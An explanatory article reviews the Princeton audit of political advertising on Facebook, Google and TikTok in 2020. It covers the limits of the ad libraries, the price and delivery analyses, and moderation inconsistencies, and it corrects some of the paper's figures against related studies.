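# Orestis Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues on how algorithms distribute political ads on Facebook, Google and TikTok

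## What did the study examine, and could the ad libraries show whom campaigns targeted?

*How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (2022) is an audit of political advertising on Facebook, Google and TikTok in the two months before the US presidential election of November 2020. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, Christelle Tessono, Arvind Narayanan and Mihir Kshirsagar wrote it at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy and presented it in August 2022 at AIES, a conference on artificial intelligence, ethics and society. A platform's software determines what a campaign pays for an ad and who sees it. The authors wanted to know how much of this an outsider could reconstruct from the records the platforms publish. They used only public data and concluded that the records reveal far too little.

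Papakyriakopoulos trained as a civil engineer in Athens, took a doctorate in computer science in Munich and came to Princeton as a postdoctoral researcher. He later worked at Sony and has been professor of societal computing in Munich since 2024, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Dr. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos*. In 2020, before the Princeton study, he, Juan Carlos Medina Serrano and Simon Hegelich examined Facebook's and Google's records of political ads from Germany's 2019 European election campaign. They used the mix of people an ad had reached to infer whom the party had wanted to reach, and found that the major parties did very little microtargeting (aiming ads at narrow groups). The Princeton study gives reasons to doubt that inference.

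### How an online ad is sold

In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) describe how Facebook sells ad space, which they studied by buying more than $13,000 of political ads there. The advertiser supplies the ad and does the *targeting*, which means choosing who may see it. The advertiser can select places, ages and genders, or traits that Facebook has inferred, such as "Likely engagement with US political content (Liberal)". It can also upload names, email addresses or phone numbers, which Facebook matches to its accounts to form a "custom audience". A "lookalike audience" extends such a group to other users whom Facebook judges similar.

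Next the advertiser chooses an objective, such as reaching as many people or getting as many clicks as possible, and sets a budget. Advertisers can set their own bids, but it is hard to do this well without knowing the state of the auction. The natural choice is to set only a budget and let Facebook do the bidding, using a method it does not publish. At this stage Facebook also shows an estimate of how many people the budget will reach. The Princeton team based its main test on estimates of this kind.

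After Facebook has reviewed the ad, its algorithm chooses who within the targeted audience actually sees it, a step called *delivery*. Whenever a user is about to see an ad, Facebook runs an auction among all the ads whose audience includes that person. The highest bid does not always win, because Meta, Facebook's parent company, also considers the ad's quality and how likely the user is to engage with it, as The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* explains. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists similar factors: the bid, the campaign goals and a quality score. Each showing counts as one *impression*, and advertisers usually compare prices by the cost per thousand impressions. While the ad runs, the platform sends the advertiser a detailed report on its delivery.

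A campaign defines the target audience for a political ad, and the platform chooses which people in that audience see it. Outsiders need to see both choices to hold either the campaign or the platform accountable.

### What the ad libraries disclosed

An *ad library* is a public, searchable archive in which a platform lists political ads with some data on sponsor, cost and reach. Facebook, Google and Twitter opened theirs in the summer of 2018. Edelson, Dey and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency*, trace the libraries to the controversies over propaganda ads and privacy breaches that followed the 2016 election. The Princeton team writes in its summary of the audit, *New Study Analyzing Political Advertising on Facebook, Google, and TikTok*, that the companies hoped voluntary disclosure would stave off the Honest Ads Act. That bill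 in Congress would have imposed transparency duties on platforms that carry political ads.

Google's ad library listed the ages, genders and places that the advertiser had targeted, while Facebook's listed the ages, genders and states of the people who had seen the ad, with nothing about targeting. Nobody could therefore compare the targeted audience with the actual audience for the same ad.

The platforms' targeting tools also differed. In late 2019 Google announced in *An update on our political ads policy* that election advertisers could target people only by age, gender and location down to the postal code. They could still use contextual targeting, which places ads according to what a person is reading, watching or searching for. Facebook kept its more elaborate tools, which were interest categories, custom audiences and lookalikes, but its ad library, unlike Google's, left out targeting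 information. The monitoring group Who Targets Me saw the effect of Google's policy in Joe Biden's advertising. According to its *What Google's targeting ban has meant in practice*, his YouTube ads resembled television spots with a broad appeal, while his Facebook ads asked narrower groups to sign up, donate or volunteer.

Both libraries also gave a *reporting range* instead of an exact figure for each ad's impressions and spending. Google's lowest ranges were "up to 10,000 impressions" and "up to $100", and one of its higher spending ranges ran from $1,000 to $50,000. Facebook's were finer at the bottom, starting with fewer than 1,000 impressions and less than $100, but Edelson and colleagues found that 82% of the political ads on Facebook fell into that lowest spending range. They could also check how much Google's ranges concealed, because Google separately published exact totals for each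 advertiser. The minimums of the ranges added up to $11 million, while the true total was $45 million. Twitter published exact figures for each ad, so exact reporting was possible. Meta's data had changed little by the next presidential election. The October 2024 data in *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025) still consist of ranges for spending and impressions, and of audience figures that describe delivery, not targeting.

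### Three criteria, and the data

US law sets no standard for online disclosures of this kind, so Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues put together three criteria of their own.

- **The platforms' own aims.** Do the libraries make political advertisers accountable? Facebook's policy names that purpose. It says nothing about holding Facebook itself to account.
- **The rules for broadcasters.** Does the public learn as much as it does about radio and television, where stations must keep open files on the political ads they accept and the rates they charge?
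- **All that the platforms know.** Does a platform publish everything it holds on targeting, on the audience and on the workings of its algorithms? At the very least, the authors argue, the public should get whatever the advertiser gets about costs, impressions and targeting.

That minimum is not hard to defend, because the platform has already compiled the information and gives it to an outsider. Facebook usually objects by citing users' privacy, a concern that applies much more to an ad shown to eighty people than to one shown to eighty thousand.

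The dataset holds 749,556 Facebook ads from 803 advertisers and 117,607 Google and YouTube ads from 490 advertisers. All ran between September 1 and November 4, 2020, a window the team chose to match the legal definition of "electioneering communications". The team included only advertisers who had spent at least $100,000, so the findings may not hold for small local campaigns. The dataset still covers about 65% of the political ads on Facebook in those weeks and 83% of those on Google. It has a gap at the end because Facebook accepted no new political ads in the last week before the election.

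The team needed other methods for TikTok, which banned political ads and had no library of them. They crawled 2,690,923 ordinary videos from more than 61,000 creators. They found the videos through trending political hashtags and added those of 96 political influencers and "hype houses" (accounts that several influencers run together), 40 of them Democratic and 56 Republican. The crawl ended on October 15, when TikTok changed its internal interface. The videos carry no targeting data. The team used them to study moderation, a platform's removal or labelling of content under its own rules.

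### The dataset the team turned down

A better source on Facebook's targeting did exist. In February 2021, the company let approved academics see the targeting choices behind more than 1.65 million political ads from the three months before the election. The files covered interests, behaviours, custom audiences and lookalikes, and in many cases showed whether the advertiser had used an option to include or exclude people (Facebook, 2021). Facebook acknowledges in *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads* (2021) that academics had told it this information was missing. Researchers could work with the files only inside a controlled system called FORT (Facebook Open Research and Transparency), and only after signing a contract.

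The Princeton team applied in March 2021 but never signed Facebook's contract. Papakyriakopoulos, Gorham and colleagues explained why that August in *Facebook's Illusory Promise of Transparency*. Facebook had called the contract "strictly non-negotiable" and said that a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required it, but later conceded that there was no such legal mandate. The team was most worried about a clause that allowed Facebook to review drafts before publication and have "Confidential Information" removed. They asked whether findings about how Facebook's system targeted political ads would count as confidential, but got no answer.

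The worry looks reasonable given the contract, which classed information about Facebook's products, technology and data processing systems as confidential, according to Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project*. Facebook told Digiday that its review had never led it to reject a paper, and that hundreds of researchers at more than 100 universities had signed. That may well be true, but a team about to spend months studying how the ad system works could not count on it. The researchers also wanted to test what the public can see, and restricted data would not have helped with that. Without the FORT files, though, they had to infer from indirect signs what those files recorded directly.

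### Ads in Spanish

The Google and Facebook ad libraries give the impression that the campaigns targeted broadly. On Google, Biden's campaign restricted 3% of its ads by age and 1% by gender, and Donald Trump's restricted almost none by either. Most ads were limited to particular states (81% of Biden's, 69% of Trump's), and fewer than a fifth were limited to a county or postal code. Facebook's figures, which describe the people who saw the ads, vary more by age but are otherwise similar.

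Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues doubted this picture, so they looked for ads whose content made the intended audience obvious. They found every Biden and Trump ad in Spanish using language-detection software followed by a manual check. Google's library held 1,724 of these ads. Most had no demographic targeting and went to areas without large Hispanic populations. Even when campaigns specified postal codes, those areas were on average no more than 30% Hispanic for ads on Google and 12% for ads on YouTube.

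A campaign has little reason to pay to show Spanish ads to people who mostly do not speak the language, so something the library omits must have steered the ads. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues suspect contextual targeting, which could match the ads to searches typed in Spanish or to Spanish-language videos. This is the likeliest explanation, since Google's policy expressly allowed it. They do not pursue the possibility that the platform's delivery system was partly responsible, without any instruction from the campaign. An auction that rewards relevance will tend to favour Spanish speakers for a Spanish ad, and Ali and colleagues showed on Facebook that an ad's content alone can change who sees it. The Spanish ads are therefore good evidence that the disclosed criteria do not account for the audience, but weaker evidence about whether the campaign or the platform selected it.

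The team found 626 Spanish-language ads on Facebook but could not tell whether they went to Spanish-speaking neighbourhoods, because the ad library gave audience locations only by state.

### The dummy ads

The team also used prices to look for undisclosed targeting criteria. If a library lists everything an advertiser specified, a new ad with the same specifications should cost roughly the same per impression. A much higher or lower cost for the original ad may mean that the advertiser used a criterion the library didn't disclose.

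To get prices for comparison, the researchers opened advertiser accounts on Facebook and Google and set up four *dummy ads*, hypothetical ads for which the platform estimates cost and reach. They recorded the lowest and highest number of impressions the platform predicted for each ad at various budgets, which on Google ran from $10 to $1,000,000. They interpolated between these points to get a range of plausible costs at every level of spending. In an invented example, if a platform predicts between 5,000 and 20,000 impressions for $100, the plausible cost per thousand is between $5 and $20. They then compared real ads with this range, labelling those that overlapped with it "plausible targeting" and those outside it "unexplainable targeting".

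| Platform | Real ads compared with the dummy ad | Share outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Targeted at the whole US, all ages and genders | about 2% |
| YouTube | Targeted at women aged 25 to 34 in Pennsylvania | 13% |
| Facebook | Seen by women of all ages in California | 14% |
| Facebook | Seen across the US by all ages and genders | over 27% |

The gap between Google's 2% and Facebook's 27% is poor evidence that hidden targeting was rarer on Google, because Facebook's finer reporting ranges make a mismatch easier to detect. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues give the example of two ads, one shown to 500 people for $5 and the other to 9,000 people for $90. Both cost one cent per impression, but Google's library reports each as up to 10,000 impressions for up to $100, which hides an eighteenfold difference in scale. The ranges can also hide differences in price. An ad that got 500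 impressions for $90 ($180 per thousand) would have the same entry as one that got 9,000 impressions for $5 (about 56 cents per thousand). With ranges that wide, a small ad will overlap with almost any band. The researchers say the true discrepancy on Google may be much larger than they measured.

The Facebook comparisons have their own weakness. A dummy ad specifies whom to target, but the team could sort the real ads only by who had seen them.

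An ad outside the band proves less than the label "unexplainable targeting" implies. The dummy ads ran in a different period from the real ones, and auction prices depend on who else is bidding that day, which makes the last weeks before a presidential election unusual. The authors concede this and call the analysis illustrative. The campaign's objective also matters, since an ad that Facebook steers towards likely clickers may not cost the same per impression as one it spreads as widely as possible. Content can affect the price too. When Ali and colleagues showed conservative users one ad for Bernie Sanders and one for Trump, from the same account at the same time, the Sanders ad cost $15.39 per thousand impressions and the Trump ad $10.98. An estimate based on audience and budget will not capture that 40% difference, because the targeting was the same.

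The authors reply that even if timing or the auction caused the discrepancies, the public still cannot tell whom a campaign wanted to reach or what it paid to do so, and the libraries fail by the platforms' own standard. This is a valid criticism of the libraries, but it does not support the paper's stronger claim that the test indicates undisclosed targeting by the campaigns.

An ad *inside* the band is even weaker evidence, because an ad aimed at an uploaded list of donors may cost about as much per impression as one aimed at everybody. The authors nevertheless take such an ad as a sign that the library listed the targeting options the campaign really used. Other researchers had already found more direct traces of hidden targeting on Facebook. MIT Technology Review's *The weirdly specific filters campaigns are using to micro-target you* reported on data from New York University's Ad Observatory,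 in which the two campaigns' filters ranged from all users aged 18 to 65 to people with an interest in Lin-Manuel Miranda. Who Targets Me's *"Decoding" 500,000 ads from the 2020 US election* describes a project called Decoder, in which the group read the tracking codes in the ads' links to work out how the campaigns had targeted them.

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a March 2026 paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, used Meta's internal records to measure this hidden targeting in the six weeks before the 2020 election. Among the Facebook users in their control group, 62% of political ad impressions were "list-targeted", meaning that the advertiser had uploaded a list of people, aimed at visitors to its website, or used a lookalike audience. For presidential ads the share was 73% or 90%, depending on how broadly the term is defined. The public library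 showed none of this targeting. The comparison with the dummy ads is rough, because the Princeton team counted ads and Allcott and colleagues counted impressions, but shares of 14% and 27% outside the band suggest that the price test missed most of the hidden targeting on Facebook.

The same records help explain why the library showed so little sign of narrow targeting. Weighted by impressions, 74% of political ads on Facebook had an audience between 40% and 60% male, and most reached a wide range of ages. A list of a party's supporters includes men and women of all ages in every state, so its breakdown by age, gender and state looks much like that of a television ad's audience.

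## Did the algorithms charge campaigns different prices and skew who saw their ads?

Television stations have to charge rival candidates the same prices, so Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues checked whether Facebook and Google did too. They also checked whether the platforms' ad delivery algorithms favoured some groups of users over others.

### The rule on television

In the 60 days before a general election, and in a shorter window before a primary, an American broadcaster may charge a candidate no more than its *lowest unit charge*, the lowest price any advertiser pays for the same class and length of airtime in the same period. At other times, it must offer *comparable rates*, meaning that a candidate pays no more than other advertisers do for comparable airtime. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces both rules, and its staff also watch for stations that limit the reach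 of a candidate's ads.

No such rule covers online ads. A campaign finance lawyer explained in The Markup's *Facebook Charged Biden a Higher Price Than Trump for Campaign Ads* (2020) that online price gaps are legal if they arise from the platform's own business practices and some candidates are better at exploiting the system.

The broadcast rule also covers only the price of a given slot, so a candidate who buys time during the evening news in Boston will still pay more than a rival who buys breakfast television in Boise. Two campaigns can pay very different average prices on television without any station breaking the law. Applying an equivalent rule online would require comparing what two candidates pay to reach the same users at the same time, which the ad libraries don't allow.

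### The price regressions

For Facebook, the team fitted a linear regression to the Biden and Trump ads. The outcome was the number of impressions an ad got per dollar. The model estimated how this changed with the share of the audience in each state, the share in each combination of age and gender, the ad's start date, and the campaign that paid for it. (The methods section describes the outcome as cost per impression, but only impressions per dollar fits the results.)

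In their summary of the audit, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues write that Biden's campaign got about 27 impressions per dollar "on average" and Trump's about 18. These figures match the regression's two campaign coefficients, 27.53 and 18.27, which are the model's starting levels before adjustments for the audience and start date, not averages. They convert to about $36 and $55 per thousand impressions, but they describe an imaginary ad with no viewers in any of the listed age groups. The meaningful number is the difference between them, which shows that a Trump ad got about nine fewer impressions per dollar than a Biden ad for an audience with the same mix of ages, genders and states.

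How much money that amounts to depends on how expensive the audience was to begin with. The prices below follow from the paper's coefficients, with the start date set to zero.

| Audience | Biden, cost per thousand | Trump, cost per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level of the model | $36 | $55 |
| Women aged 35 to 44, Kentucky | $15 | $17 |
| Women aged 35 to 44, Pennsylvania | $26 | $35 |
| Women aged 35 to 44, Massachusetts | $44 | $75 |
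| Women aged 65 and over, Pennsylvania | $43 | $70 |

People between 25 and 54 were cheaper to reach than younger or older people, while gender made no difference to the price. Ads were cheapest in Kentucky, Idaho and Mississippi and most expensive in Washington DC, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. The individual figures deserve little weight because the linear model is unreliable at the extremes. For example, it predicts minus 13 impressions per dollar for a Trump ad shown only to women over 65 in Washington DC.

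Google's reporting ranges are too wide for this calculation, so the team used an ordinal logistic regression, which estimates the odds that an ad falls into a higher impression range, given its cost range, format and targeting. The coefficient for Trump over Biden is 0.34, which means that a Trump ad had about 1.4 times (e^0.34) the odds of a higher impression range than a Biden ad in the same cost range. If a Biden ad had an even chance of passing 10,000 impressions, a comparable Trump ad had a chance of about 58%. Trump's ads appeared to be cheaper than Biden's on Google, the reverse of the result for Facebook.

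In the model's estimates, ads aimed at postal codes were also among the most expensive, and ads aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds were by far the cheapest. The age estimates are based only on the few ads that specified an age.

The Google result is fragile, because one ad may have cost $1,000 and another in the same cost range $50,000. If Trump's ads in that range typically cost $30,000 and Biden's $5,000, Trump's would have had more impressions even if the price per impression were the same.

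### The Markup's figures

The Markup (2020), a news site that investigates technology, had compared the two campaigns' Facebook prices shortly before the election and found that Biden paid more. It used ads from July 1 to October 13 and took the midpoint of each reporting range. Biden paid an average of $25.52 per thousand impressions and Trump paid $23.09. Biden's campaign would have saved about $8 million at Trump's average price. The gap was widest in swing states in July and August, when Biden paid $34.34 and Trump paid $16.55.

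The price gap then reversed. For swing-state ads that started on or after September 1, Trump paid $28.21 and Biden paid $25.19. The Princeton data begin on the same day, so the two analyses agree that Trump paid more in the autumn, at least in swing states.

The two analyses disagree on how much more Trump paid. His price was 12% above Biden's in The Markup's swing-state figures and about 50% above it at the starting level of the Princeton model. One possible reason is the treatment of very small ads. The Markup left out ads that cost less than $100 or had fewer than 1,000 impressions, because the ranges given for spending and impressions are too coarse to estimate their price. This removed 55% of Biden's ads and 79% of Trump's. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues mention no such step. If they kept these ads and used midpoints, an ad in the lowest range for both spending and impressions would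 count as $50 for 500 impressions, or $100 per thousand, regardless of its actual price. A much larger share of Trump's ads were very small, so this alone could have inflated his apparent price.

### How an auction produces price gaps

Facebook did not dispute The Markup's numbers. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said that "all ads, from all advertisers, compete fairly in the same auction" and that prices vary with the advertiser's targeting and bid strategy. He did not respond when The Markup asked whether Facebook had checked its relevance algorithms for political or other bias. The Markup's editor, Julia Angwin, nevertheless wrote in *Are Facebook’s Black Box Ad Pricing Algorithms Good for Democracy?* (2020) that she saw no reason to suspect partisan bias.

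The design of the auction is enough to produce large gaps. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which Meta ranks the ads competing for a user:

**total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click or donate. Suppose an ad needs a total value of five cents to be shown to a particular user. If Meta's quality score is worth three cents, the advertiser has to bid only two cents, or $20 per thousand impressions. If the score is worth one cent, the advertiser has to bid four cents, or $40 per thousand, so the ad costs twice as much under the same rules and competition.

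The campaign's objective also affects what it pays. A request for donations does best in auctions for people who are likely to give, but other advertisers may want to reach the same people. A campaign that wants to reach every voter in a small area will eventually have to pay for those who are expensive to reach, which a campaign with looser aims can avoid.

The Biden and Trump campaigns' digital directors explained The Markup's findings differently. Biden's, Rob Flaherty, said campaigns pay different prices because they pursue different audiences with different strategies. Trump's, Gary Coby, said more people want to watch a Trump video.

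Prices varied widely even within one campaign. The Markup found a Biden ad about health care that cost an estimated $2.30 per thousand impressions among Minnesotans. A week later, an identical ad cost $129 among Floridians. Because both ads were Biden's, favouritism towards a candidate cannot explain the 56-fold difference.

The Princeton regressions do not include bids, objectives, uploaded lists or predicted relevance. Allcott and colleagues found that most presidential ad impressions on Facebook went to list-based audiences, so two ads with the same mix of ages and states may have had quite different audiences. The authors acknowledge that they cannot tell what caused the gaps. They are right that the campaigns paid different rates, but their results are not evidence that either platform favoured a candidate.

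Ali and colleagues came much closer to the broadcast standard, because their paired ads for Bernie Sanders and Trump had the same timing, audience and budget. In a week-long test, they limited each ad to one showing per user. By the end, reaching a thousand liberal users had cost $21 with the Sanders ad and over $40 with the Trump ad. Among conservatives, the Sanders ad cost more. The campaign whose politics didn't match the audience's paid between two and three and a half times as much as its opponent to reach the same people. In 2018, a Facebook executive had put the effect of the relevance subsidy at around 10% in either direction.

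To test whether the price difference arose because the algorithm had learned that users reacted badly to the other side's ads, the researchers made ads that looked identical to users, with an American flag and a call to register to vote. People who clicked reached a government website, but Facebook's crawler, the program that inspects the pages behind ads, received a copy of either Trump's or Sanders's campaign site. The ad still cost 1.4 times as much when that site belonged to the side the audience opposed, and this held for both sides. Users' reactions could not have caused the difference, since they all saw the same ad and page.

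This is the best evidence that Facebook's system priced political messages by their content. A television station could not charge a candidate more for a message that suited its viewers less well. Campaigns from both parties paid less to reach their own supporters and more to reach other voters, so the pricing hindered persuasion more than it hurt either candidate.

### The same ads on two platforms

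Google's ad library listed only how ads were targeted, while Facebook's listed only who saw them. To study delivery, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues therefore looked for ads that the campaigns had run on both platforms. They found 35 image designs, which accounted for 12,448 ads on Facebook and 3,055 on Google, and 72 video designs, which accounted for 13,840 and 4,383. If Google's library showed that a campaign had not restricted an ad by gender or age, they assumed the same for the matching ad on Facebook. Under that assumption, any gender or age imbalance in the Facebook audience came from the algorithm.

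The authors call this a strong assumption, and it is hard to accept. Google had banned the uploaded lists that campaigns relied on at Facebook, and Biden's campaign used the two platforms for different purposes. An ad open to all ages on Google could easily have gone to a list of mostly older donors on Facebook. The library would then show an older audience because of the campaign's list rather than the algorithm.

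The team looked at the gender of people shown Biden's video ads. On Facebook, the audience was on average 45% men and 53% women, close to the make-up of Facebook's American users. The split varied considerably between ads, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

For age, the researchers examined Trump's image ads and reported a marked skew. People aged 45 to 54 made up 21% of the ads' audience but, according to the paper, only 7% of Facebook's users. The 7% figure is wrong. The paper cites NapoleonCat's *Social media users in United States of America*, where this group's share is 14.4% of users in December 2020. The paper's user shares for all three age groups are half of NapoleonCat's, after rounding. The researchers seem to have used the figures for one sex, or an average of the two.

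| Age group | Share of the ads' audience | Share of users, as in the paper | Share of users, both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 6% | 8% | 15.2% |
| 25 to 34 | 16% | 13% | 26.2% |
| 45 to 54 | 21% | 7% | 14.4% |

The correction holds only if the audience shares cover both sexes. The paper describes them as shares of "individuals", and the arithmetic also suggests that they cover both. If they too were halved, the three groups would really make up 86% of the audience, leaving only 14% for everyone aged 35 to 44 and everyone over 54. That is hardly credible for Trump ads.

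With the right baseline, the ads' audience is still skewed by age, but differently. The ads over-represented people aged 45 to 54 by a factor of about 1.5, not three, and reached far fewer 18- to 24-year-olds than the paper's comparison suggests. People aged 25 to 34 were under-represented, not over-represented as the paper reports. The choice of month hardly matters, because NapoleonCat gives similar shares for December 2019. The corrected pattern is also what one would expect if the campaign had simply aimed at likely Trump voters.

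The number of users in each group is a poor benchmark because some people use Facebook much more than others and so see more ads. Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, in a discrimination case over housing ads, used a better one. Imana and colleagues explain that it compares an ad's audience with the share of all ad impressions that each group within the targeted audience had received in the previous 30 days. Outsiders cannot calculate those shares from an ad library.

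### Stronger evidence on delivery

Ali and colleagues chose the audience themselves, so they did not have to guess how the ads were targeted. Facebook did not tell advertisers the party of the people who saw an ad, but it did report their region. The researchers uploaded lists of registered Democrats from one part of North Carolina and registered Republicans from the other, so that a viewer's region revealed their party. They repeated this with the regions swapped. The combined audience was about evenly split, yet Democrats made up almost 70% of the people who saw the Sanders ad and less than 40% of those who saw the Trump ad. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that a neutral ad encouraging people to vote reached an audience that was 47% Democratic.

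These ads were set to seek clicks, so some sorting by party is unsurprising. But the skew also appeared when the researchers asked Facebook only to reach as many people as possible, and when they used the flag ads that looked identical to users. It was weaker for larger audiences and did not appear among people on lists of political donors, perhaps because Facebook knew too little about them. The team could not say how large the effect was for a presidential campaign with a long advertising history.

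In June 2026, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) published large-scale evidence from real campaigns in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*. They analysed more than 110,000 Facebook and Instagram ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections in 25 countries. Unlike the Princeton team, they had Meta's data on the ages and genders each advertiser had targeted, so they could focus on ads open to both men and women. They compared populist parties with others, controlling for the ads' images and tone, age targeting, timing, competition and country.

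Ads from populist parties had a more male audience, with the male share minus the female share 6.2 percentage points higher. The male share itself was therefore only about three points higher, since a shift from an even split to 53.1% men and 46.9% women widens the gap by 6.2 points. The paper's abstract presents the 6.2 points as the increase in the male share. An appendix repeats the analysis with the male share itself. The estimate for far-right parties halves, as it should, from 7.0 to 3.5, but the estimate for populist parties stays at 6.2, which looks like a mistake. The stated margin of error also seems too small, because several variants of the model have standard errors about ten times as large. Even with those larger errors, the effect would differ clearly from zero.

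A shift of three points is modest next to the differences between countries. In Germany, men's share of the views of populist ads exceeded women's by 21 points, while in Estonia women's exceeded men's by 10. It is also unclear how much of the shift the algorithm caused. Bär and colleagues suggest that the system learns from past engagement and that men may engage more with populist content, but they make no causal claim. Their targeting data cover only age and gender, so a party that uploaded a list of its mostly male supporters would appear to have targeted everyone.

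## Did the platforms apply their own rules consistently?

In 2020, Facebook, Google and TikTok each decided for themselves what counted as a political ad. On Facebook and Google, that decision also determined which ads the public could still look up after they had run.

### What counted as political

Facebook defined political ads broadly. According to *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* by Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), the definition covered any ad by or about a candidate, a party or a political action committee (PAC, a group that raises and spends money on elections), as well as ads about elections and referendums and ads that sought to influence opinion on a "social issue". Google's definition was narrower. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues write that it depended solely on who the advertiser was, although their overview of the platforms lists "issue" as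 a second test. TikTok's definition was about as broad as Facebook's, but TikTok used it to keep political ads off the platform. In 2019 the company said it would refuse ads for or against any candidate, leader, party or issue at federal, state or local level, according to IBTimes UK's *TikTok bans streaming of political ads*.

Suppose an environmental charity bought ads that demanded a climate law but named no politician. Facebook's library would list them, but Google would keep no public record of them if it considered only the advertiser's identity. The team's data are consistent with this. In Facebook's library, 45% of advertisers were not registered with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law, compared with 25% in Google's. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) made up 23% of Facebook's advertisers and 8% of Google's.

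The definitions probably don't account for the whole gap. NGOs looking for donors and members had good reason to prefer Facebook, where they could upload lists of supporters. FEC registration is also a rough guide to which advertisers are political, because the agency deals only with federal elections. The biggest unregistered spender on both platforms was the campaign for California's Proposition 22, a state ballot measure. Facebook's list of unregistered advertisers also includes WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, and the US Census Bureau. Some of the matching looks wrong, because Google's list includes the committee of Theresa Greenfield, a US Senate candidate in Iowa who had to register with the FEC.

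Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that upheld disclosure rules for broadcast ads, to support a wider definition. The passage they quote concerns the public's interest in knowing who is speaking about a candidate shortly before an election. That is a good argument against a test based only on the advertiser's identity. It gives less support for including the charity's climate ad, which mentions no candidate.

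### Removed ads and their surviving copies

Facebook's library flagged the ads the company had removed, so the team could search for the flag. Google left a removed ad's entry in place but covered its content with a red banner. To recover the content, the researchers crawled Google's archive repeatedly from September to November 2020 and once more in January 2021, then compared the copies. They identified 8,635 removed ads on Facebook and 9,735 on Google and YouTube. Google had removed another 451 before the team could save them.

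They then looked for other ads with the same content as a removed one.

| Platform | Ads removed | Removed designs that also had copies left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.3% | 75% |
| YouTube | 4.5% | 65% |
| Facebook | 1.2% | 51% |

Across the platforms, 11,549 ads stayed up even though the same platform had removed at least one identical ad. On Facebook, the removed ads had received about 200 million impressions, and the identical ads that stayed up had received about 440 million.

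The removals affected many advertisers, but the paper's figures for how many are unreliable. It reports that Google removed ads from 256 advertisers and YouTube from 307, or 18% and 22% of all advertisers. But the dataset contains only 490 advertisers for the two platforms combined, which would make the shares 52% and 63%. For Facebook, the text gives 266 affected advertisers and the tables give 253.

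Google's higher removal rate does not mean that it was stricter, because a platform that stops more ads at the start will have fewer to remove later. An ad that fails Facebook's initial review never enters the library. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the US before the election because the advertisers had not completed its authorisation process.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues conclude that moderation was inconsistent and that the surviving copies spread "problematic content" even further. Their conclusion assumes that the platforms removed the ads for their content. If a PAC runs an image with the required disclaimer and a T-shirt seller runs the same image without one, Facebook's rules require it to remove the seller's ad and keep the PAC's. A platform may also remove an ad because the sponsor lacks authorisation, the linked page breaks a rule, or the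 ad ran when the platform did not allow political ads. The team matched the ads by content but not by any of these other features.

Many of the surviving copies probably came from the same campaign, with the same disclaimer and link, so some of the 11,549 are likely to be real lapses. Nobody can tell from the libraries how many. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues write that the libraries never explained a removal. That is slightly too strong, since Facebook's library marked ads that had run without a disclaimer, but the libraries gave no reason for other removals.

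When the researchers checked by hand 200 ads that Facebook had labeled as removed, 35 of them (17.5%) no longer carried the label. Facebook may have reversed these takedowns. Le Pochat and colleagues saw it reverse 1,413 takedowns, possibly after appeals, but those were only about 1% of the takedowns they studied. If Facebook did restore the 35 ads, it may have been correcting mistakes, but the library kept no record of the correction.

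A cleaner way to test moderation is to submit the ads oneself. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) submitted ads before the 2018 midterm elections for things like Veterans Day events and national parks, which a careless reviewer might mistake for political ads. Facebook wrongly blocked 10 of 238 ads and Google blocked none. Because the test included no ads that broke the rules, it could not show whether Google was more accurate or wasn't enforcing its policy.

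### Facebook's search for undeclared ads

Le Pochat and colleagues measured both kinds of error. Facebook requires advertisers to declare their political ads and attach a disclaimer naming who paid. It then uses software and some human reviewers to look for ads that should have carried a disclaimer but didn't. If it catches one already running, it takes the ad down and keeps a copy in the library.

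The library's data interface, which the Princeton team used, returns only ads that Facebook has already identified as political. To find political ads that Facebook had missed, Le Pochat and colleagues copied the library's web pages every day from July 2020 to February 2021. These pages show every ad an advertiser is currently running, political or not. The researchers checked each ad again 14 days after they first saw it to find out whether Facebook had identified it as political. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers around the world.

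To estimate how often Facebook wrongly took down ads, three of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 300 American ads that it had removed as undeclared political ads. They judged that 166 (55%) were not political under Facebook's own definition and that 65 clearly were, and they could not agree on the other 69. Most of the 166 were about commercial products, health or COVID-19.

The researchers counted the ads Facebook had missed by looking at pages belonging to candidates, parties and other plainly political organisations. Facebook's policy requires such advertisers to declare every ad, so the researchers did not have to interpret the content. These pages ran 116,963 ads that the advertisers had not declared and Facebook had not caught.

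*Summary of findings*, from the team's research centre, Cybersecurity for Democracy, reports that Facebook made the wrong decision on 83% of undeclared ads. This figure is the number of missed ads plus an estimated 40,191 wrongly caught ones, divided by 189,641, the number of undeclared ads that either Facebook or the researchers considered political. The estimate applies the American error rate to the whole world and counts disputed ads as correct catches. Leaving out the disputed ads lowers the share of American catches that were right from 45% to 28%.

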